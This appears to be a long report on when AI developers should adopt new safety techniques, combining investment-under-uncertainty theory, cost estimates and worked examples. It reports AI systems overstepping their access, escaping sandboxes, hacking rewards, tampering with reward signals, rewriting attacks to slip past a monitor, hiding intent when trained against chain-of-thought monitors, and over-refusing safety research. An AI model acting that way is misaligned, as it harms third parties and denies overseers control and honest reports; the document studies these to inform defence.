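# When to adopt new safety techniques in production AI systems

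## What is being decided, and why the date matters

Companies that build AI systems use many techniques to keep those systems from doing harm, such as training models to refuse some requests and running software that monitors what a model does. Researchers keep proposing replacements and additions, and developers have to decide whether and when to put each one into a system that people already use. If a developer waits, the people exposed to a fault in the meantime are often not the ones who would pay to fix it.

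A production system is an AI system in real use, including use inside the company, together with the training, serving and monitoring machinery behind it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that spent an hour during an evaluation finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It then posted its results to the public code-hosting site GitHub, where outsiders picked them up. In this report, the incumbent is the safety technique now in use, which may be no technique at all, and the candidate is the one under consideration.

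### Where a technique enters the system

A candidate can enter at five places, and the place largely settles how soon it can start work.

Some safety techniques change the examples, tasks or scoring used to train a model. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The usual problem is reward hacking, in which the model collects the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February of that year, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments (the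 simulated tasks in which the model practises) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Changes to data and rewards also work by changing the weights, but a developer can take a trained model and train it further for one purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists methods such as fine-tuning on examples of refusal and "unlearning", which tries to remove particular dangerous knowledge after the main training. OpenAI did something similar when it found that its models were getting worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. It trained the long-running model to remember them, and the model then followed its instructions for longer.

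A monitor checks a model's inputs, outputs or the steps in between for signs of harm while the model runs. Anthropic now has one that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Many monitors are themselves language models, which makes them expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. Activation probes cost much less because they are small classifiers that read internal activity the model already produces. Google DeepMind has put such probes into Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

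Access limits restrict what a model can reach without changing the model. Anthropic, for instance, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a process running there can reach the internet only where someone has opened a route.

Finally, evaluations change what a developer decides to release, but they don't make a model safer by themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

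Engineers can change a monitor or an access limit on any day, and the new version applies to the next request after they install it. They can make a probe stricter just by moving its threshold. A change to data, rewards or weights has to wait for a training run, which has its own schedule. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month, rebuilt the machinery, and required every repaired environment to pass review again before it entered another run. A new reward that was ready in the first week would have had to wait until the freeze ended. A developer can write an evaluation at any time, but it takes effect at the next release decision.

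The division is not clean. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, so changing the weights usually means changing the monitor too. A monitor used during training can also affect what the model learns. Before Anthropic used its escape detector in reinforcement learning, it modified the detector so that the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it. Timing is hardest for developers who publish their weights for download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that these developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, so they need to build most of what they want into the model before release.

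The date also matters because a safety technique already in use can become inadequate when the system around it changes. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests where they acted through software tools, and largely blamed the alignment training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat conversations without tool use, which had been sufficient while people mostly chatted with models. A developer who reviews techniques only when a better one turns up will miss this kind of failure.

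### Four actions and two errors

A developer considering a new safety technique can adopt it now, pilot it, reject it, or wait. Adopting it now means committing the resources needed to switch, most of which can't be recovered if the technique fails, and letting it affect the live system. A pilot is a limited trial to gather evidence. It may cover a small share of traffic or run as a shadow deployment, in which the developer records the technique's outputs without acting on them. Rejecting the technique ends its consideration. Waiting keeps the current technique in place and lets the developer decide later, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value.

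*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) does not distinguish between waiting and rejecting. In its model of how firms take up AI, waiting costs nothing, so a firm never gains by ruling out a deployment for good. Tewari adds that a cost of staying ready would change this. Safety techniques clearly have such a cost, because somebody has to follow each candidate's progress and retest it on each new model. Waiting is also what happens when nobody decides, and a team with a dozen candidates "under review" has probably not decided anything about most of them.

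A developer who adopts a technique too early spends engineering time and computing on something that does not work, or that does not work well enough to justify them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first classifiers for blocking attempts to get round a model's safeguards added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Monitors can also block users' honest work, and Kramár and colleagues stress how closely an attacker's request resembles the ordinary questions of people who defend computer systems. The technique may also do harm of its own. In one small instance, the honesty reward in Anthropic's February run taught the model a bad habit.

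A developer who adopts a working safety technique too late allows harm that it would have prevented, much of it to people who had no say. For example, Claude entered computer systems during tests that the systems' owners were not running. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and only afterwards added monitoring that could intervene immediately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. If that is right, a good part of the recent damage came from late adoption rather than gaps in the science.

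Developers have an incentive to delay because adopting early brings them computing bills and complaints within days, while the harm from adopting late may fall on a stranger and never be traced to a decision. Developers do suffer from their own lateness once an incident becomes public (Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer), but by then the harm has happened. Outside pressure can counter this incentive, though clumsily. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* first assumes that a developer chooses the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. It then says this model fails when the developer is mainly trying to satisfy regulators, staff or the public, because the measures that satisfy them may not be the ones that reduce the risk.

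Governments face a version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A developer is better placed in one respect, because it owns the system and can run the trial itself.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

How well a monitor works depends on its false-flag rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. Suppose a monitor reads 10,020 conversations in a day, 20 of which are harmful. It flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, a false-flag rate of 1%, and misses 5 of the 20 harmful ones, a miss rate of 25%. Reviewers then have 115 flags to read, of which 15 are real. About seven in eight flags are false, despite the 1% false-flag rate, because harmless conversations are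 so much more common.

The developer could lower the threshold so that the monitor flags more conversations. It might then catch 18 of the 20 harmful ones and flag 400 of the harmless ones. The miss rate would fall to 10% and the false-flag rate would rise to 4%, with three more harmful conversations caught and 300 more honest users interrupted. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the three conversations would have led to, which can't be determined from statistics about the monitor.

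Someone still has to decide how much each kind of error matters, and Kramár and colleagues published their choice. In setting thresholds for their probes, they weighted the false-flag rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, reasoning that real attacks are very rare and that the probe should almost never flag an ordinary user. They weighted false flags on harmless security questions less than half as heavily as misses. A developer guarding against help with biological weapons could reasonably choose very different weights, and might then adopt a monitor that Google DeepMind would reject.

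Both rates also depend on reviewers judging each case correctly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed sound warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. Such mistakes also make the monitor seem less accurate than it is.

### Why the evidence is thin when the choice arises

A candidate technique usually has good laboratory results, but these may not hold in production. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% when the attack was inside a very long prompt full of harmless computer code. A developer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the probe imperfect but useful. Better designs fixed most of this problem, but the team had to know to test for it.

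New training methods have a similar weakness. Anthropic lists several limits of its work on having Claude devise fixes for alignment failures. The failures were narrower than those in production, the tests were proxies for real misbehaviour, and the researchers checked for damage to only a limited set of abilities chosen beforehand. They also did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which a production model is likely to undergo.

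More careful research will close some of these gaps in evidence but not all of them, because models and attacks keep changing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) attributes the gaps partly to the pace of development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on them. Attackers also change their methods in that time. A model may be out of service before anyone has a full year of results on the technique that protected it.

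Waiting for evidence can also be circular, because some facts about a technique emerge only once it is in use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the successor to Anthropic's first classifiers, reports refusal rates on real traffic from the first week after deployment. A technique that nobody deploys can't produce such evidence, and the lack of it then counts against adoption. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 21 production systems and finds no deployments of "intent anchoring", an approach that would have language models replace human judgement about what a user intends, despite five recent academic papers on it. This gap could reflect the same circularity, but the survey interprets it as a sign that production teams have learned from experience to trust human involvement more. Each explanation could be true of different techniques,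 and an outsider has no easy way to tell which applies. Pilots exist largely to provide the missing evidence before full deployment. OpenAI learned of its long-running model's misbehaviour through limited, monitored use, after its existing evaluations had missed it.

Little published work addresses the timing decision directly. The closest is Tewari's formal model of whether to deploy, pilot or wait, but it covers companies adopting AI for profit, and Tewari works at a venture capital firm. A company that waits in that model gives up its own earnings, whereas a developer that delays a safety technique leaves other people exposed to a risk. Redwood Research writes about which measures a developer will choose and much less about when. Anyone making the decision therefore has to combine the general theory of investment under uncertainty, which was not written with safety in mind, with developers'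 reports on their own conduct, in which they choose what to disclose.

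## Estimating what it costs to switch and what it costs to wait

A developer considering a safety technique needs to estimate what it would cost to put the technique into service and how much harm people will suffer for each month without it. Neither estimate has to be precise, since the developer mainly needs to know whether one is much larger than the other. The cost is easier to estimate because the developer's accounts already include salaries and computing bills, but not the harm that a missing safeguard would have prevented.

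### What it costs to switch

The largest item is often engineering time, which engineers would otherwise have spent on other work. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic put no price on this, but 150 people for two months comes to 25 person-years.

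Safety techniques vary widely in how much computing they need. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues tested a text watermark that slowed a small Google model by 0.57%, whereas a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the computing bill. Installing a technique can also introduce faults that affect users. In August 2025, an update to the software that serves Claude Opus 4.1 made some responses worse for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it, according to a company notice reproduced by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models. The update was not a safety measure, but a monitor installed in the same software could fail in the same way.

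Wrongly refused requests are harder to count because many users leave without complaining. A developer can estimate the total harm by multiplying the number of harmless requests by the false-flag rate and by the harm a refusal does to the person who gets it. Training can cause wrongful refusals, as can monitors. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a rise in refusals to help with AI safety research. Staff traced it to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour, which had led the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style.

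Developers tend to budget for validation once, although much of it recurs with every new model. They may also have to halt other work during the switch. OpenAI, for example, committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. A new technique can also damage a safeguard that was working, and developers are most likely to leave this out of their estimates because it appears in no budget.

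| Cost | When it arises | What the developer recovers by withdrawing the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Mostly at the start, then upkeep | Future upkeep, and any tools that the next candidate can use |
| Computing | As long as the technique runs | All future spending, if the hardware has other uses |
| Slower or worse responses | During installation, and sometimes throughout | Future quality, but not users who have left |
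| Wrongly refused requests | As long as the technique runs | Future requests, but not users who have left |
| Validation | At the start and again with each new model | Future rounds only |
| Halted work | During the switch | Nothing |
| Damage to other safeguards | From the training run or change that causes it | Sometimes nothing, unless an undamaged copy of the model exists |

A sunk cost is one that the developer cannot get back. The developer should count it in full before the switch, when it can still be avoided, and ignore it afterwards. A team deciding whether to keep a disappointing monitor should compare what it will cost to run next month with the harm it will prevent in that time, however much the installation cost. The cost of changing training is mostly sunk once the run ends. Most of a monitor's cost comes from running it, so a developer who is unsure can try one and stop without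 losing much.

### What it costs to wait

The cost of waiting for a month is the product of three quantities:

**cost of waiting = harm rate × severity × share prevented**

The harm rate is the number of harmful events per month with the current safeguards. Severity is the average damage per event, including damage to people outside the company. The share prevented is the fraction of these harmful events that the candidate would stop. A candidate that catches 80% of attacks may have a share prevented close to zero if the current safeguards already catch the same attacks.

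Developers can estimate a harm rate from logs, incident reports and audits of random samples, but only for the parts of the system they monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's risk report that February had not considered the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it still revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and said that other unknown gaps of this kind now seemed more likely. Developers should therefore set the upper end of their estimated harm rate well above the rate they have observed.

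To estimate the share prevented, a developer can test the candidate on known cases and then on cases designed to evade it. Anthropic did both with its monitor for reward hacking during training. In the first test, the monitor flagged about 90% of realistic hacks often enough to raise a severe alarm. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably detected. One attempt at each hack lowered detection, but never below the alarm threshold. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's explanations, the model got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold. If the monitor still catches only 60% of the hacks it would otherwise detect, the 90% falls to 54%, which gives a rough range of 54% to 90%. Anthropic regards the harder test as unrealistically severe for a monitor that it keeps out of training. However, the true share could be lower than 54%, because an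 alarm prevents nothing until somebody acts on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs an AI agent for business customers and is considering a new monitor. It expects 0.5 to 4 harmful events a month, with average damage of $50,000 to $2 million per event, and it expects the monitor to prevent 30% to 80% of events. Multiplying the three low figures gives $7,500 a month in prevented damage, and multiplying the three high ones gives $6.4 million. That range is too wide to use, but the three quantities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the company is 90% sure of each range, treats the three as independent and assumes a long upper tail (a log-normal distribution), the combined 90% range is about $25,000 to $1.9 million a month, with a median near $220,000.

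The average is about $520,000, more than twice the midpoint, because a small chance of very costly events pulls it up. A company that wants to minimise total losses should use the average. If the monitor costs $600,000 to install and $100,000 a month to run, it recovers its installation cost in about six weeks at the average and five months at the midpoint. At the bottom of the range, it never covers its running costs.

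The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it bears only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss from waiting is about $52,000 a month. That is less than the monitor's running cost, so a company that counted only its own losses would never install it.

Severity is usually the least reliable of the three figures, and some harms have no agreed price. In that case, the company can calculate how much damage an average event would have to do for the monitor to cover its running costs. With the midpoint harm rate and share, the threshold is about $145,000. People who can't agree on an exact figure for the damage may find it easy to agree on whether it is above or below this threshold.

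### What postponed upkeep cost Anthropic

Anthropic's account of its training pipeline in 2026 shows that a fault does less damage when it is found early. Anthropic lost only three days of training to the February fault in Claude Mythos Preview, because staff noticed it while they still had a clean checkpoint. It had been less lucky with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it did not detect that model's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

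After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic expanded its checks from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 the review was falling behind, and a person still had to judge each environment it flagged. Anthropic also found that some runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The software that calculated rewards should not have had access to this text. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations and found other faults, which it blamed on accumulated messy code.

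The exposure affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic lacked the easy way back that it had in February.

During the freeze that began in April, environment owners tested and repaired their environments while other teams rebuilt the machinery. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and every flagged environment needed repair and re-certification. Rewards and environments must now follow a common specification, and Anthropic added technical barriers to make it harder to train on reasoning by accident.

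Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) gives an outside guess at the work needed to prevent the exposure. It estimates a few person-hours to notice the fault in the earlier models and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would fairly reliably catch faulty environments before training. One suggestion is to read 100 random samples of what the reward software receives. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000.

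Redwood Research labels this account wild speculation, and hindsight makes any fault look easy to find. The sampling would have worked only if the person reading the samples knew that reasoning was not supposed to be there. It would also almost certainly have missed an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6. That error exposed less than 0.01% of samples, so a check of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

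Anthropic fixed much more than this one fault during the freeze, so not all of the time it took can be attributed to the missing check. But the difference is large enough that the comparison holds even if the estimates are far off. If prevention had taken ten times as long as Redwood Research guessed, it would have required about 20 person-weeks, and a month's freeze uses that much time once it holds up five people. By postponing upkeep, Anthropic replaced a small amount of ongoing work with a large interruption, and the backlog determined when it happened.

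The flawed environments may have done harm in the meantime, and an Anthropic experiment gives some idea of what kind. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations, and training on 80 known bad environments is much worse than training on a mix in which they are a minority. So the experiment shows what severe neglect could lead to, but it can't be used to estimate a rate of harm. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents that did occur.

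### Why training on reasoning can ruin a monitor

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought is useful because models often write down what they are about to do, including when they are about to cheat. If the reward depends on that text, the model can earn a higher score by cheating less, or by cheating just as much without mentioning it. The reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the second lets the model keep whatever it gained by cheating.

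In a hypothetical case, a model cheats in 50 of every 1,000 runs and writes down its intention to cheat in 40 of them. The monitor flags those 40 and misses the other 10. After the developer trains against the monitor, the model still cheats in 50 runs but writes down its intention in only 10. Flags have fallen by three quarters, which looks like a great success, but undetected cheating has risen from 10 runs to 40. The developer would see the same drop in flags if the model had actually started cheating less.

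Safety researchers writing in 2025 and 2026 have broadly advised developers to keep such monitors out of training. Anthropic's policy is to reserve its monitors and audits for testing. When one reveals a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces it, try out fixes on that evaluation, and then train on data from a source separate from both. Anthropic admits one deliberate exception, in which filters that could read the chain of thought screened some training examples taken from earlier models.

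The drawback of this policy is that it takes time. Anthropic took several months to develop its remedy for blackmail by models acting as agents. It has deliberately left whistleblowing without a remedy because it has not done the investigation that a sound one would need. Training directly on the monitor's verdicts would be quicker, and would look cheaper in any budget that left out the damage to the monitor.

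It is unclear how much damage the accidental exposure did. Anthropic is uncertain whether the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it, but considers this plausible. Redwood Research says the error significantly reduces confidence that the written reasoning would reveal bad intentions, and warns that later models could inherit the problem if developers use this reasoning to start their training. It also gives two reasons to be less concerned. Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, and the accidents were probably not the main reason that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Redwood Research thinks a more likely cause is that Claude models do not separate their thinking sharply from their answers, so ordinary training on answers affects both.

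A developer can count this damage in the estimate as a drop in the share of harm that the existing monitor prevents. Suppose a monitor stops 60% of harm that would otherwise cost $300,000 a month, and a new training method would reduce that to 45%. The developer should then add $45,000 a month to the cost of the new method for as long as the affected model stays in use. The 45% will be a guess, because the developer would normally measure the drop with the monitor that has just become unreliable.

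### Two estimates of what a watermark costs users

Google and OpenAI both studied what users would lose, or think they had lost, if their chatbots watermarked text. Their results became public within a three-month period in 2024 and seem to contradict each other.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, changes only how the software makes that draw. It uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to give each possible token a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. The first score decides the first round, the second score decides the second, and so on until the winner becomes the next token. Over a long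 passage, the winners' scores average higher than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure this. With two candidates in each match, each token is still chosen with the probability the model gave it, averaged over the random scores, so quality should not suffer.

Dathathri and colleagues tested a watermark on the live Gemini service. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference. Google then put the watermark into Gemini.

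OpenAI had its own watermark but did not release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) summarises an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough text, so engineering was evidently no obstacle. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, and nearly 30% had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks "and a rival didn't" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Willison, 2024).

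The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* left out the condition about a rival, which made it seem that nearly a third of users objected to watermarks themselves. A worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned that same month found that the public supported a tool to detect AI text by four to one, although 69% of ChatGPT users expected that detecting cheats would lead to false accusations.

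Google's test measured whether the watermark made answers worse. It could not show how many people would leave if they knew that others could identify their text as AI-generated, because a student who feared being caught might still give a good answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI surveyed people about leaving, but they were saying what they would do in a hypothetical market. Neither company published an estimate of how many users a watermark would drive away.

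OpenAI also gave public reasons unrelated to losing customers. It said that people could trivially defeat the watermark, for instance by having another model rewrite the text. Even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong identifications across a large volume of text, and the tool might be unfair to people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. These objections concern the share of misuse the watermark would prevent and the harm done by false flags, neither of which a customer survey measures.

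The law has since made much of this argument moot. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's guide, the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on 2 December. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply. Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

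InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini and has open-sourced the text version. OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in October 2026 and, according to Clubic, switched it on in ChatGPT in November. It applies to EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that developers elsewhere who build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn it on. OpenAI says that in its tests the watermark did not affect its models' capability or speed, or how their responses read, which agrees with what Google found two years earlier.

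The watermark is still easy to remove. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) gives OpenAI's detection rates as about 95% for 400-token passages and 80% for 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 62% (Clubic reports 66%), and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17%. A developer estimating the share prevented would need one figure for people who paste text unchanged and a much lower one for people trying to hide its origin. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

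Anthropic went further than OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, the company watermarks all text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and is working on older ones. Clubic reports that it does so worldwide. In the EU, the law now removes most of the risk that OpenAI's users described in 2023, because rivals have to mark their text too. Outside the EU, people who dislike Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, which doesn't have one there. Anthropic has therefore accepted the situation that OpenAI's survey asked about, and its usage figures would be better evidence than the survey of how much usage a watermark loses.

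## Choosing between adopting now, piloting and waiting

Economists who study investment have shown that adopting whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost is an unreliable rule when the money can't be recovered and the decision can be postponed. The rule compares adopting now with never adopting, so it ignores the option of adopting later with better information.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. An owner who waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, can expect a profit of $386 in today's money. Waiting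 means giving up the first year's sales, but it avoids the risk of spending $800 on a factory that turns out to be worth $550. The option to wait is therefore worth $86.

Even in this example, building at once is sometimes better than waiting. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the protection it gives. The owner should also build the $800 factory at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

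### How far benefits should exceed costs

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how large a margin a firm should demand when the uncertainty never fully goes away. The firm can pay a sunk cost I at any time in return for a project worth V. This value moves up and down at random, and its volatility σ is the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year. The firm should invest only when V reaches a threshold V\*:

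**V\* / I = β / (β − 1)**

The number β depends on the volatility, on the yearly interest rate r, and on δ, the share of the project's value that the firm loses by waiting a year:

**β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}**

A firm that holds out for a higher threshold V\* makes a bigger profit, V\* − I, but has to wait longer for it. Because of the expected delay, that profit is worth only (V/V\*)^β times as much today, so the firm loses more by holding out when β is high. Suppose β is 2 and the project is currently worth exactly its cost of $1. A plan to invest when the value reaches $1.50 is worth 22 cents today, compared with 25 cents for a plan to invest at $2 and 22 cents for a plan to invest at $3. The firm does best to wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

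Using ordinary figures (an interest rate of 4%, a volatility of 0.2 and a yearly loss from waiting of 4%), Pindyck gets a β of 2, which means a firm should wait until benefits are twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same threshold under assumptions they considered reasonable. A firm should therefore hold off on a project whose benefits exceed its costs by 80%, even though the project easily passes the simple rule.

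Dixit and Pindyck (1994) develop the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* by comparing investment opportunities to financial options, which give their holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. They stress that firms cannot undo most investments and that the uncertainty is ongoing. If a firm could always get its money back, waiting would have no value. Some safety techniques are much harder to undo than others, so a developer who can switch off a monitor and save its running costs has much less reason to wait than one considering a change to training.

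### Why delay is worth less when harm continues

A factory owner who waits loses some sales. A developer who waits to install a working safeguard allows the harm it would have prevented to continue, and in the formula this loss is δ. Raising δ from 4% to 20% a year, with nothing else changed, raises β from 2 to about 9.2 and lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.12. The developer should then adopt once the expected benefit is 12% above the cost. The formula gives these thresholds for other combinations:

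| Benefit lost by waiting a year (δ) | Threshold V\*/I at volatility 0.2 | Threshold V\*/I at volatility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 3.73 |
| 8% | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.17 |

For many safety techniques, the loss from waiting is far above 20% a year. Suppose a monitor fits only the current model, which will stay in service for a year. Each month of waiting uses up a twelfth of the monitor's useful life, a rate of about 100% a year. At that rate, the threshold is 1.02 with a volatility of 0.2, 1.08 with a volatility of 0.4, and still only about 1.5 with a volatility of 1. These figures are a rough guide because the formula assumes that the firm can wait forever, but a developer in this position has little reason to wait until the benefit is twice the cost.

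Waiting until the benefits exceed the cost by some margin may still be sensible. In an earlier draft of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) found that a firm might be right to wait for benefits as much as 20% above cost, even when it expected the value of those benefits to fall by 25% over the coming year.

If a government builds a canal through the Everglades, it damages the ecology permanently, but if it defers, it can still build later. This asymmetry is the reason for requiring the canal's expected benefits to exceed its costs by a margin. The asymmetry is weaker for safety techniques, because people harmed during the delay may never recover. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) studies a similar problem, in which the sunk cost of an environmental policy is a reason to wait and the lasting damage from pollution is a reason to act now.

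In one of his examples, ending the emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton, which may rise or fall. Under a standard calculation, society should act once the damage reaches $16 a ton. Allowing for the uncertainty doubles this threshold to $32, so society should wait. If the pollutant dispersed more slowly, more of the damage would last and both thresholds would be lower, but the second would still be double the first.

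According to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage. A developer therefore can't justify immediate adoption just by pointing out that harm is permanent. However, Pindyck's example differs from most decisions about safety techniques in two ways. Society can't recover any of the policy's cost, whereas a developer can switch off a disappointing monitor. Society also learns about the damage just by waiting, but a developer usually learns little about a technique until somebody tries it.

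### A worked case

Suppose a company is considering a new monitor that it thinks has a 0.6 chance of working (p). All the numbers here are invented. If the monitor worked, it would bring a benefit of $0.4 million a month, net of running costs (g), which is close to the average in the earlier invented estimate. If it didn't, the company would waste $0.1 million a month on running costs (c). The company expects to replace the underlying model in 12 months, which would make the monitor useless.

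Installing the monitor has a sunk cost of K. The company can instead run a pilot that takes two months (τ) and costs 0.2 (s). The pilot shows whether the monitor works but prevents no harm while it runs. A company that adopts immediately also learns after two months whether the monitor works, and can then switch it off if it doesn't.

If the company adopts now, it pays K and has a 60% chance of gaining 12 months of benefit, worth 4.8, and a 40% chance of wasting 0.2 on running costs, for an expected value of 2.8 − K. If the company pilots first, it pays 0.2 and has a 60% chance of then installing the monitor for the remaining ten months, which is worth 4.0 − K, for an expected value of 2.2 − 0.6K. Rejecting the monitor is worth zero.

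| Switching cost K | Adopt now | Pilot first | Reject | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.02 | 0 | Adopt now |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | Pilot first |
| 4 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Reject |

The choice changes from adopting to piloting when the switching cost, K, passes 1.5, and from piloting to rejecting at about 3.7. When K is 4, even a successful pilot would not be worthwhile, because the ten remaining months of benefit would only just offset the cost of installation.

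Adopting now beats piloting when:

**pτg + s > (1 − p)(K + cτ)**

The left side is what the pilot costs the company, which is the price of the pilot plus the chance that the monitor works times the benefit a working monitor would have brought during those two months. The right side is what the pilot saves, which is the chance of failure times the money the company would sink into a failed monitor. With K at 2.5, the pilot costs 0.68 and saves 1.08. With K at 0.3, it still costs 0.68 but saves only 0.2. The 12-month horizon does not appear in the rule because a working monitor brings the same benefit from the third month onwards whichever way the company started. The horizon matters only when the company compares these choices with rejecting the monitor.

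The company doesn't need to know p precisely. At a switching cost of 2.5, piloting is the best choice for any p between about 0.13 and 0.71. An engineer who gives the monitor a 30% chance and a colleague who gives it 65% should both vote for the pilot.

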